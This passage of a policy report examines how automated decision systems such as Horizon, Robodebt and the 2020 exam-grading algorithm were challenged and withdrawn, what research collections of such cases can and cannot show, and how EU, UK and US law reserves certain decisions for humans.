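The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about the presumption in January 2025 and accepted in its announcement, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, that Horizon had shown the rule's limitations. A year later nothing had changed, and members of the House of Lords tried to use a bill on victims and courts to force a decision. The charity JUSTICE supported new conditions for admitting computer evidence in its briefing to them, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

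In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. By March she had a more flexible version that would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if no reasonable challenge was possible, or if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. A defendant could then have contested a system like Horizon, without affecting the use of routine mobile phone records.

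Successive governments had objected that a stricter rule on computer evidence could delay the courts, because almost every criminal case involves such evidence. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the sub-postmasters, answered with examples the minister had sent him. According to Parallel Parliament, digital evidence in France must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols, yet criminal courts in both countries function. The comparison is rough because these countries run trials differently, but it weakens the claim that a stricter rule would be unworkable.

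The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026. Arbuthnot accepted the compromise but called it an "absurdity" that the presumption itself would remain. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could make her case without proper access to the system that had produced the evidence. Rules requiring prosecutors to disclose error records early could address her concern. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made by the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee in June 2026, mostly cover other matters, such as domestic abuse and defendants who refuse to attend sentencing.

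Some of the old cases are also unresolved. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an earlier accounting program run from floppy disks. The Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefits. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's reviews of those cases were still delayed.

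### Four days or a quarter of a century

| Case and start | Decision removed | Error | Exposed by | What forced the change | Correction lag | Restored beyond money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, July 2015 | Whether a person had really been overpaid | Averaged income over the year | Claimants, legal aid lawyers, researchers | Federal Court case and concession | 4 years 4 months | Department must prove income |
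| Michigan MiDAS, October 2013 | Whether a claimant had lied | Treated mismatches as fraud | Claimants and lawyers, then the state auditor | Lawsuits and complaints | 22 months | An employee must judge intent |
| Arkansas home care, January 2016 | How many hours of care to give | Fixed hours that the state could not justify | Legal Aid and its clients | State court ruling on public notice | About 3 years to withdrawal | Better notices and appeals, but not nurses' discretion |
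| England's exam grades, August 2020 | Which grade a student deserved | Tied students to their school's past results | Students and teachers | Protest and a ministerial decision | 4 days | Teachers' grades, for two summers |
| Horizon, 1999 | Whether a shortfall was real | Software faults created false shortfalls | Sub-postmasters and journalists | Civil case, then an Act quashing convictions | Over 26 years, with the presumption still in place in March 2026 | Convictions quashed, but no change to the presumption |

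Neither the number of people harmed nor early knowledge of the fault explains these differences. Robodebt lasted more than four years, even though it affected 433,000 people and Australian officials had legal warnings before it began.

Students in England had the advantage of receiving their results on the same morning, so thousands could see at once that others had the same complaint. Each could also compare the calculated grade with a teacher's. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time, and a person who got one might reasonably suspect a mistake in her own records. Sub-postmasters were even more isolated, because the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

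The government also had a replacement ready, because teachers' grades were already on file for every student. University places were about to fill up, so delay would have harmed the government too. In Arkansas, by contrast, the federal government refused to pay for a return to nurses' judgement, and the state replaced its algorithm with another one.

The financial cost of withdrawal also mattered. Generous grades cost the Treasury little in the short run, although universities had to find room for more students. Ending Robodebt meant giving up expected savings and admitting the government owed people hundreds of millions of dollars. Admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on every shortfall the Post Office had collected and every conviction it had won.

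Larger collections of cases point to some of the same conditions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) links the speed of withdrawal to public awareness of a system and the visibility of criticism. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) adds tangible harm and the availability of a workable alternative. The five cases here cannot show which of these conditions matters most, particularly since nearly all of them were present in the exam grades case.

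Horizon was also harder to correct because its errors discredited the people who reported them. A student with a poor grade could still credibly say the grading model was unfair, but a sub-postmaster who blamed the software was a suspect with an obvious motive to lie, and after a conviction she was a criminal. Each guilty plea made Horizon look more reliable to the next court.

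## Comparisons across many withdrawn systems

Five well-known failures are too few to show which conditions lead an institution to give up an automated system. Researchers have therefore gathered dozens of cases and looked for patterns. Four of these collections describe well how challenges unfold, but none can show how often challenges succeed.

### Where the cases came from

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned. The team, from the Data Justice Lab, a British research group, asked experts for examples and searched the web for more.

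Johnson and colleagues looked for campaigns against algorithms instead, so their collection includes some that had not succeeded. They searched three incident databases and consulted experts, then picked 40 cases in which critics wanted an organisation to drop an algorithm. They favoured cases with enough public documents to reconstruct the events, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised no further themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms and were still using 16. A product counted as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it.

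Pi and colleagues began with 87 candidate cases from an incident database, news reports and earlier studies. They kept 43 in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable institution.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, combined a survey with public records from AIAAIC, a crowdsourced catalogue of controversies over AI and algorithms. Of the catalogue's 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 used a word such as "suspension" or "withdrawal" for the organisation's response, and 91 of those described an AI system that somebody had actually abandoned. In the survey, 28 people who work on AI described 12 systems that their organisations had dropped and five that they thought should have been dropped.

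Pi and colleagues cite Johnson and colleagues as a source for 14 of their 43 cases, including the exam grades and the Arkansas algorithm, so where the two teams agree, they do so partly because they are describing the same events.

The collections also cover more than decisions about people. Pi and colleagues include a copyright suit and a dispute over a planned data centre. The researchers recorded whether a system stopped, not whether anybody regained a decision, so the following two cases both count as abandonment. In December 2020 Stanford's hospital dropped an algorithm that had left front-line staff out of the first round of Covid vaccines, and people guided the allocation instead, which was a correction. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association closed a chatbot that had given users weight-loss tips, but the chatbot had replaced a human helpline, and closing it did not by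 itself bring the helpline back.

### The reasons institutions gave

The most common factor in Redden and colleagues' list was the government's own doubt about whether the system worked, which appeared in 31 of the 61 cases. Criticism or protest by civil society groups was a factor in 26 cases, critical media investigations in 24, and legal action in 19. Officials' worries about privacy, fairness or bias were a factor in 13, and a critical review by an official body in 12. Most cases had more than one factor, and the average was about 2.4.

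Nine of the 19 cases classed as "legal action" involved a city council vote to ban facial recognition or predictive policing, so courts and formal complaints can account for ten at most. Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after putting them into use, 18 had faced a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had received investigative or critical media coverage.

These counts depend on what institutions said in public. An agency facing a lawsuit may prefer to say that its software performed poorly. Chappidi and Singh describe Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University that critics accused of producing misinformation. When the university took it down, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

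Insiders gave different reasons from those in the public record, as Chappidi and Singh's two sources show:

| Reason that contributed | Incident records (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff or others | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems during development | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational priorities and politics | 10 | 9 |
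| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Some of the incident figures differ slightly in Chappidi and Singh's text, but not enough to change the contrast. The survey column includes five systems that went ahead despite the respondent's doubts. Of the 12 that organisations dropped, 11 had run into problems during development and three had raised ethical concerns. One team wanted to identify high-risk fishing operations but had no reliable record of which vessels had broken the rules.

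Much of the contrast comes from Chappidi and Singh's sources. People report cases to AIAAIC because something harmful or controversial has happened, and 85% of the abandoned systems there were already in use. Many of the surveyed projects ended before release, when hardly anyone outside the organisation could have objected. The survey is small and its participants volunteered, so its percentages would probably change with another group. But it shows that organisations abandon some systems for mundane reasons, and that lists of scandals will miss these systems.

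### From discovery to decision

Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Someone learns that a system exists or does harm, then critics gather evidence and publicize what they find. They argue with the system's owner until the owner or a higher authority decides what to do. "Death" is the period after abandonment, when the institution has to replace the system and people harmed by the system seek redress. Campaigns can skip phases or return to earlier ones.

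The first phase can take a long time. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students then used a records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods concerned. Later phases can be quick. Oregon had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. A US senator asked the state about racial bias, and two weeks after the story Oregon decided to stop using it.

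Johnson and colleagues also name seven factors that affected whether an algorithm was withdrawn and how fast. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Owners found it easier to drop a stand-alone chatbot than software that a benefits office depended on. Early public notice, access for outsiders who wanted to test the system, visible criticism and lawmakers willing to act all favoured withdrawal. So did a clearly stated purpose, because it gave critics something definite to argue against.

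Missouri published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for Medicaid care before using it. Early notice let legal aid groups and researchers work with home-care nurses to estimate the effect on 1,200 patients. Their review and a formal audit found serious errors, and the state delayed the change. It switched to the new algorithm by October 2024, and according to Pi and colleagues, fewer people lost coverage than first projected.

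In Johnson and colleagues' collection, most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice. Courts and regulators took much longer, often several years.

### Five conditions

Pi and colleagues name five conditions that helped a challenge gain or lose momentum:

- **Tangible harm that people can trace to someone.** Job applicants accused Workday, which sells hiring software, of discrimination. The alleged harm was spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, and the case was still unresolved after three years.
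- **A coalition and public visibility.** Victims of deepfake abuse and public interest groups campaigned together for a US law against it, which Congress passed in 2025.
- **The institution's costs and alternatives.** São Paulo's metro authorities argued that abandoning their facial recognition system would cost more than keeping it.
- **Enforcement capacity.** Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in four EU countries fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI €95.7 million. The company has largely avoided paying by arguing that European law does not apply to it.
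- **Framing.** A challenge to one decision may win relief for one person, while a challenge that connects many cases can threaten the whole system.

A dispute in Idaho shows how the most important condition for a correction can change over time. In 2012, Medicaid recipients sued the state over a formula that had cut their care budgets. The state called the formula a trade secret. The claimants then argued that, whatever the formula contained, they had been denied any real chance to contest the cuts. Their argument succeeded, and a 2017 settlement required Idaho to replace the tool and improve appeals. Johnson and colleagues report that the claimants' legal team had by then spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time.

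From then on the problem was enforcement. A researcher who stopped following the case in 2017 would have recorded a victory, but in March 2025 a court found the department in contempt for its delays and appointed an official to supervise it. The state had still not fully complied in 2026, 14 years after the suit began.

### How institutions resist

Institutions seldom gave way at the first complaint. Pi and colleagues sort their responses into six tactics.

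Some operators denied responsibility. When a chatbot misinformed a customer about a fare, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its ...", but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Others denied the harm. An executive at the eating disorders charity accused a user of making up its chatbot's advice. Others tried to restrict who could complain and where. Arkansas argued that people who had lost hours of care must exhaust its internal appeals before going to court, but the state supreme court disagreed.

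Institutions also defended their systems, sometimes by blaming the people who used them. After Detroit police arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the arrest on "poor investigative work". The insurer UnitedHealth, accused of using an algorithm to deny care, said that its tool only advised human decision-makers. These defences may sometimes be true, but they also support Green's warning that an institution can use human oversight to protect its software from criticism.

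The other two tactics were secrecy, through trade secrets or confidentiality agreements, and small concessions combined with delay. France's data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for its monitoring of warehouse workers, which the company continued while it appealed.

Pi and colleagues group the results into four levels. Individuals may get a decision reversed or receive compensation, the institution may repair or abandon the system, governments or companies may change wider policies, or little may happen. A dispute can produce results at several levels, and not necessarily in that order. For example, the chatbot company Character.AI restricted teenagers' access before any of the families suing it had won. The team recorded abandonment in 16 of the 43 cases and compensation in six. These counts are rough, because one of the six is a wage dispute at McDonald's that the team itself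 describes as continuing.

Of the 43 disputes, 26 had ended and 17 had not. Half of the 26 ended in the year they began, but this makes disputes look shorter than they are, because long ones are more likely to be unfinished. Allowing for the unfinished disputes, the median length is about two years. Three of the 13 that ended in the year they began brought no substantial change, including a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices and the 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause development.

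### Why these collections cannot give a success rate

These figures don't give a success rate. The share of systems withdrawn varies widely, mainly because the researchers chose their cases differently. Institutions withdrew 60% of the algorithms in Johnson and colleagues' collection and 37% of the systems in Pi and colleagues'. The share is about 4% in AIAAIC, and it is 100% in Redden and colleagues' list because they were looking for cancelled systems.

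All four teams relied heavily on cases that somebody had noticed. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that this favours prominent disputes, and Johnson and colleagues needed well-documented cases. Systems that nobody contested are almost entirely missing, as are complaints that people dropped before a journalist or lawyer heard of them.

Redden and colleagues' 61 cases also include 18 pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition, and in many of these places the authorities may never have used the technology. A council that bans something its police do not have gives up very little, whereas an agency that withdraws a working system has to find another way to do the job. The list omits councils that considered a ban and rejected it.

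Selection can even make an irrelevant condition look decisive. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 automated systems receive critical press coverage, and that the coverage has no effect, so institutions withdraw 20% of systems with or without it. Researchers looking for cases will easily find the withdrawals that followed coverage, because journalists reported both the problem and the outcome, but they will find few of the withdrawals that happened without it.

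| Invented population | Critical press coverage | No coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All systems | 200 | 800 |
| Withdrawn | 40 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Still in use | 160 | 640 |
| Withdrawn systems the researchers find | 20 | 4 |
| Systems still in use that they find | 8 | 8 |
| Withdrawal rate in their collection | 71% | 33% |

The researchers now have 40 cases, with 24 withdrawals. Press coverage seems to double the chance of withdrawal, although it had no effect. If they had collected only withdrawn systems, they would have found critical coverage in 20 of 24 cases (83%), which looks even more convincing. Selection could also hide a condition that matters. Every case in Pi and colleagues' collection involves a specific demand, so the collection cannot show whether making a demand helps.

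A selected collection of cases can still refute the claim that a condition is always enough or always necessary. Consumer groups in São Paulo publicly opposed the metro's cameras and persuaded a judge to suspend them, but a higher court reversed the decision, so organised and visible opposition is not always enough. In Chappidi and Singh's survey, half of the 12 dropped projects involved no reported feedback from users, staff or the public, so outside criticism is not always necessary. Pi and colleagues argue that strength in one condition cannot make up for weakness in another. That is plausible in Idaho, but testing it would require many cases with each combination of conditions.

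Not every withdrawal is a success. New Zealand's health service ranked patients for surgery using a score that gave some weight to ethnicity, to offset existing inequalities. A review found the score ethically justifiable, but the service dropped it in 2024 after a political backlash. People who thought the score made waiting lists fairer would count this as a loss.

### A sample that could test the conditions

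A better study would start with systems rather than disputes. Researchers could use a register of automated systems, or a government's purchasing records, to draw a random sample of the systems that agencies adopted in certain years. The sample would include systems that worked well and systems that nobody complained about. Kelley's survey of American machine shops also used a random sample.

For each system, the researchers would record early on whether the people affected knew about it, whether a replacement existed, how many other processes depended on it, and which court or regulator could intervene. They would follow every system for the same period, perhaps ten years, and note whether the agency kept, changed or withdrew it. They would also record who made the affected decisions afterwards, to see whether discretion had returned. The people judging the early conditions should not know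 the outcome, because knowing that a campaign won makes it easy to overestimate the strength of its coalition.

The sample would have to be large. If a condition raised the withdrawal rate from 20% to 30%, a study would need roughly 300 systems with the condition and 300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference would still not prove that the condition caused it. If the condition were press coverage, for example, journalists may write about the worst systems, which agencies would have dropped anyway. A natural experiment could help, such as comparing withdrawal rates in similar towns before and after some of them lost their local newspaper.

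The main obstacle is that researchers have no list of systems to sample from. Redden and colleagues found in 2022 that most of the public bodies they studied published no register of their automated systems, although a few cities, such as Amsterdam and Helsinki, did. In many of the cases they studied, the public first heard of a system from the press.

### What outlasts a withdrawal

Switching off a system does not return an institution to its earlier state. In *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Ehsan, Singh and colleagues studied the effects that remained after the exam boards withdrew the 2020 grading algorithm. They interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, one of more than 160 countries where students take British A-levels.

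The algorithm needed information that many Bangladeshi schools did not have. As in England, teachers had to supply estimated grades and rankings, and could not give two students the same rank even when they thought them equally good. Many schools had kept few records because students there traditionally do most of their work in the last month or two before the exam, so some gave students old exam papers to complete at home. Many students copied from the published answers.

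Teachers were also used to marking practice exams harshly to make students work harder, and many assumed that the algorithm would raise the grades to compensate. When the boards removed the calculation, the teachers' estimates became the results, including any they had set low because they expected the algorithm to raise them.

Ehsan and colleagues call this lasting effect an algorithmic imprint. They find it in data and procedures, in relationships between people, and in individuals' state of mind. On the day the results came out, one teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours, and students blamed the teacher personally for the algorithm's grades. The imprint also limited what the August 2020 correction achieved, because teachers regained the power to decide grades only after they had made their decisions under rules designed for the software.

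*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses the broader term "debris" for what remains after an institution withdraws an AI system. It distinguishes six kinds: lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, lost staff skills, records that still contain the system's classifications, procedures that still assume its output, and harm that nobody has repaired. Each kind has a test question. For staff skills, the question is whether employees could do the old task competently today without the system.

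The evidence is strongest for unrepaired harm. In the cases Johnson and colleagues studied, most owners who abandoned an algorithm after using it let its past decisions stand. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not review the applications their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen child welfare cases it had closed. Most owners also paid no compensation.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was a partial exception. The tax authority used an algorithm that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud, and a parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. The government offered each family €30,000, but Frimpong notes that by 2021 payments had reached fewer than half of the recognised victims.

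There is less direct evidence of lost skills. Frimpong relies mainly on general research into automation, and says that any lasting effect of Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool on its recruiters is an inference. Johnson and colleagues report that when courts struck down algorithms for assessing care, officials scrambled to create a new process and train people to carry it out. This suggests that the correction lag matters. Teachers in England had estimated grades only weeks before they got the final say, whereas an agency that has used software for twenty years may have no staff who have decided cases without it.

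Frimpong proposes that an institution withdrawing a system should preserve a record of its decisions, check what staff can still do, keep accepting complaints and name an official responsible for repairs. Frimpong acknowledges that few institutions would volunteer to document their own failures this way, so regulators or large customers would have to require it.

A product withdrawn in one place can also spread elsewhere. Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, which forecast where crimes would happen, in 2020. The company, later renamed Geolitica, had contracts with dozens of other American cities, many of them previously undisclosed. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, bought some of its intellectual property. Chappidi and Singh found similar revivals, and several of the teams they surveyed expected to return to an abandoned project when they had more time or staff.

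A ban can also weaken in the place that adopted it. San Francisco prohibited its agencies from using facial recognition in 2019, but in March 2024 voters allowed the police to try new surveillance tools for up to a year before seeking approval. New York's police stopped using Clearview in 2020, but in June 2024 a fire marshal used it to identify a protester for them. A judge dismissed the resulting case a year later.

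## Current law and practice: rights to a human decision and tools for contesting automated ones

Bans like San Francisco's apply to one technology in one place. European data protection law is broader and gives people a claim to a human decision whatever software an institution uses.

France passed the first version of the right to a human decision in January 1978, in a law on computers, files and freedoms. The law barred judges from basing any assessment of a person's behaviour on a computerised profile of that person. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People also gained the right to learn and contest the reasoning behind a computer's result when someone used it against them.

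The EU's data protection directive of 1995 adopted the weaker of these two limits but not the stricter rule for courts. Its Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and rested "solely" on automated processing meant to evaluate traits such as their creditworthiness or performance at work. The word "solely" allowed the rubber-stamping that Green criticises.

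Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept the word "solely", so it covers only fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Under guidelines from European regulators, human involvement counts only if the human has the authority and competence to change the decision.

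### Two rulings on credit scores

For years, credit agencies argued that Article 22 did not apply to them because they only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. A German woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights it gave to different facts secret.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation, because the bank would not know how the credit agency had calculated the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it. The Court also read Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

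*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned the explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A credit agency might satisfy the duty by telling the customer how the result would have changed with different data. If the agency claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy.

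### One refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €6,000. A credit agency gives her a score of 58, and the bank's program refuses everyone below 60.

1. The bank has made a solely automated decision, so it needs one of the three exceptions. It will probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract, though a bank that once used loan officers may find "necessary" hard to prove.
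2. The bank might instead have an employee confirm each refusal. If a score below 60 still leads to refusal in almost every case, as the German court said of low SCHUFA scores, the agency's score is itself the decision. The agency then needs an exception of its own.
3. Asked for an explanation, the agency might tell her that she would have scored 63 with two credit cards instead of five. If she has only two, she has found an error and can demand that the agency correct it.
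4. Under the contract exception, she can ask for a human to reconsider. A loan officer might accept proof of a new job that the agency's data did not include, or might consider everything and refuse again.

The rights therefore give her a hearing and a chance to find mistakes, but do not entitle her to the loan. They also weaken as the human role grows. If loan officers interviewed every applicant and lent to a third of those below 60, Article 22 would probably not apply to either the bank or the agency. The Court gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong, so a bank that accepts a modest number of low scorers could plausibly argue that its staff decide, even if the software settles most cases.

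### Attempts to loosen the rule

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would have turned the individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). It would also have stated that an organisation may decide by computer alone even if a human could make the same decision. In the loan example, the bank's past use of loan officers would no longer count against it.

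Member states resisted the change, and a first compromise draft dropped it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, the presidency of the Council of the EU, which represents member states, issued a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), listing seventeen measures to simplify data protection, none of which concerned automated decisions.

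The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the three institutions can begin talks only when the European Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Parliament did not have a position in late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form in December 2026. The Commission's version could return during the negotiations, though the Council has little reason to accept it.

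Britain has already made a similar change. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with rules that took effect in February 2026. For most automated decisions, an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions and can usually rely on the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, such as its legitimate interests. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", and lets ministers issue regulations on what that phrase covers.

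A British applicant can still learn about an automated decision, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest the result. But the old rule required human judgement unless there was a reason to leave it out, whereas the new one allows the automated decision first and leaves the applicant to ask for a person. If a lender refuses 1,000 people and 1% of them ask, a person looks at ten cases. The amount of human review therefore depends heavily on how many people ask, and the available counts aren't encouraging.

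### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a particular person, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers how the system is designed. Article 14 of the Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. The high-risk list includes many systems used in hiring, credit, education, public benefits and policing.

The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 obliges the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Green's evidence that people often fail at oversight applies directly, because the Act doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch a given share of errors.

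These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. Standards, guidance and national authorities were late, so the EU institutions began work on a delay. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists the proposed dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of regulated products such as medical devices. Liberties, a civil liberties group, expected Parliament to adopt the changes in June 2026. Under the proposed dates, the oversight duty would not bind a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants until December 2027.

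Liberties also objected that the same amendments weaken the duty to make sure staff understand AI, and so weaken the oversight that depends on those staff. This loss may be smaller than it sounds, because training in AI had limited value for the doctors in Pakistan who followed a chatbot's bad advice. The delay probably matters more, because organisations are buying and installing these systems now, and an override is usually easier to design into software than to add later.

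### A human must dismiss you

Protection is growing fastest, at least in law, for people who find work through apps. There are about 43 million of them in the EU, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), an article by two Human Rights Watch researchers. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives these workers more protection than Article 22 of the GDPR does.

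Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, or take another decision that does comparable harm. This rule has no exception for contracts or consent. The people who oversee the software must have the competence, training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. This protection addresses the kind of pressure some of Allegheny's child-welfare workers felt not to disagree with a score too often.

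A courier who loses access to the app must get written reasons and can ask for a review. The platform then has two weeks to give a precise answer. If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or, if it can't, pay compensation. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems, and review the systems' effects at least every two years.

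Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission urged governments that day to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only four countries met the deadline: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, which had adopted the necessary laws by the day before, and Lithuania. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also warned that some governments planned to use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law.

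The delay matters because a directive, unlike the GDPR, generally can't be enforced against a private company until a country turns it into national law. A courier in Berlin who lost an account in December 2026 could still invoke Article 22, but would have to show that the decision was solely automated. In Tallinn, the platform had to have a human make the decision. The Commission can take late governments to the EU's court, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

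Similar rules are emerging elsewhere. The International Labour Organization adopted a treaty on platform work in 2026, which governments still have to ratify. PPC Land reports that Kenya's data regulator now requires organisations to let people contest an automated decision with a human who can reverse it.

### American laws that reserve denials for doctors

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but several states require that a human make the decision when a health insurer refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary. Insurers often require a doctor to get approval before treating a patient, and may refuse it on these grounds. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care for this reason. Any software involved must use the patient's own medical history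 and circumstances, not only data about groups.

Other states passed their own versions in 2025. Maryland also barred software from denying, delaying or changing care. Arizona requires a medical director to review each such denial personally, using independent judgement. Nebraska does not let an insurer use AI as the sole basis for a denial. Texas went further and prohibited automated systems from making an adverse decision, even in part. Insurers may use them for administrative work and to detect fraud.

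These laws restrict refusals but not approvals, which makes sense because an approval seldom hurts the patient. But the algorithm still has considerable influence over refusals. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests for knee scans. The software approves 8,500 and sends the other 1,500 to a doctor, each with a suggested refusal and draft reasons. The doctor refuses 1,450 of them. The doctor made every refusal, but the software determined which patients could be refused and what the doctor read first.

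An insurer can also leave the doctor's formal authority intact while pressing other staff to follow the tool's predictions. UnitedHealth has said its tool only advised people, but STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers at a subsidiary expected staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the tool had predicted. None of the five laws sets a minimum time for the doctor's review or limits how many cases a doctor may decide in a day.

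The laws also have limited reach. About two-thirds of Americans with employer insurance are in plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law largely keeps states from regulating. Medicare, the federal programme for older people, has its own rules. In January 2026 it began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to check requests for certain treatments before Medicare will pay. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of what Medicare saves.

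### How often people ask, and how long reviewers look

A right to review does little for people who never use it. The only large counts of how often people use one come from American health insurance, and they cover refusals in general because insurers do not report which ones involved an algorithm.

| Setting | People who asked for a review | Decisions changed after review | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
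| Insurance bought on the federal marketplace, 2023 | Under 1% of refused in-network claims | 44% | Nobody has counted |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for prior approval, 2023 | 11.7% of refusals | 81.7%, in full or in part | Nobody has counted |
| One Cigna system, two months of 2022 | Company expected about 5% | Not published | 1.2 seconds on average for the original refusal |
| Platform workers surveyed in Texas | Not published | Nearly half of those deactivated were later cleared | Not published |
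| Automated decisions under Article 22 | Nobody has counted | Nobody has counted | Nobody has counted |

The first two rows come from KFF, a health policy research group, which analysed insurers' reports to the government. Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run for older people, refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 374,000 of these refusals, and the insurers reversed about 306,000 of those.

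Insurers reversed nearly 10% of all refusals on appeal, which sets a rough lower limit on the share that would be reversed on review, even if every refusal that nobody appealed was correct. The upper limit is 82%, the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The data can't narrow this range further. A reversal also doesn't always mean the refusal was a mistake, since some appeals succeed only because the doctor sends a missing document.

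The Cigna figure comes from a 2023 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation. The insurer's software compared each claim with a list of tests that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the system applied to routine tests patients had already received and helped it pay doctors faster.

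A doctor approved each of those refusals, so a rule that only required a doctor's decision would not have stopped them. California's and Arizona's rules about individual circumstances are stronger, but to enforce them a regulator would have to find out what the doctor looked at. Timing records, which insurers' systems already keep, would be useful evidence, but no state makes insurers publish them.

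In Europe, companies don't even have to report how many people ask for human intervention. A survey by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had the right to ask for it. Human Rights Watch's survey in Texas suggests that reviews can matter a great deal to the people who get them. Nearly a third of the workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The survey relied on workers' own accounts, so it can't show how many of the deactivations were justified.

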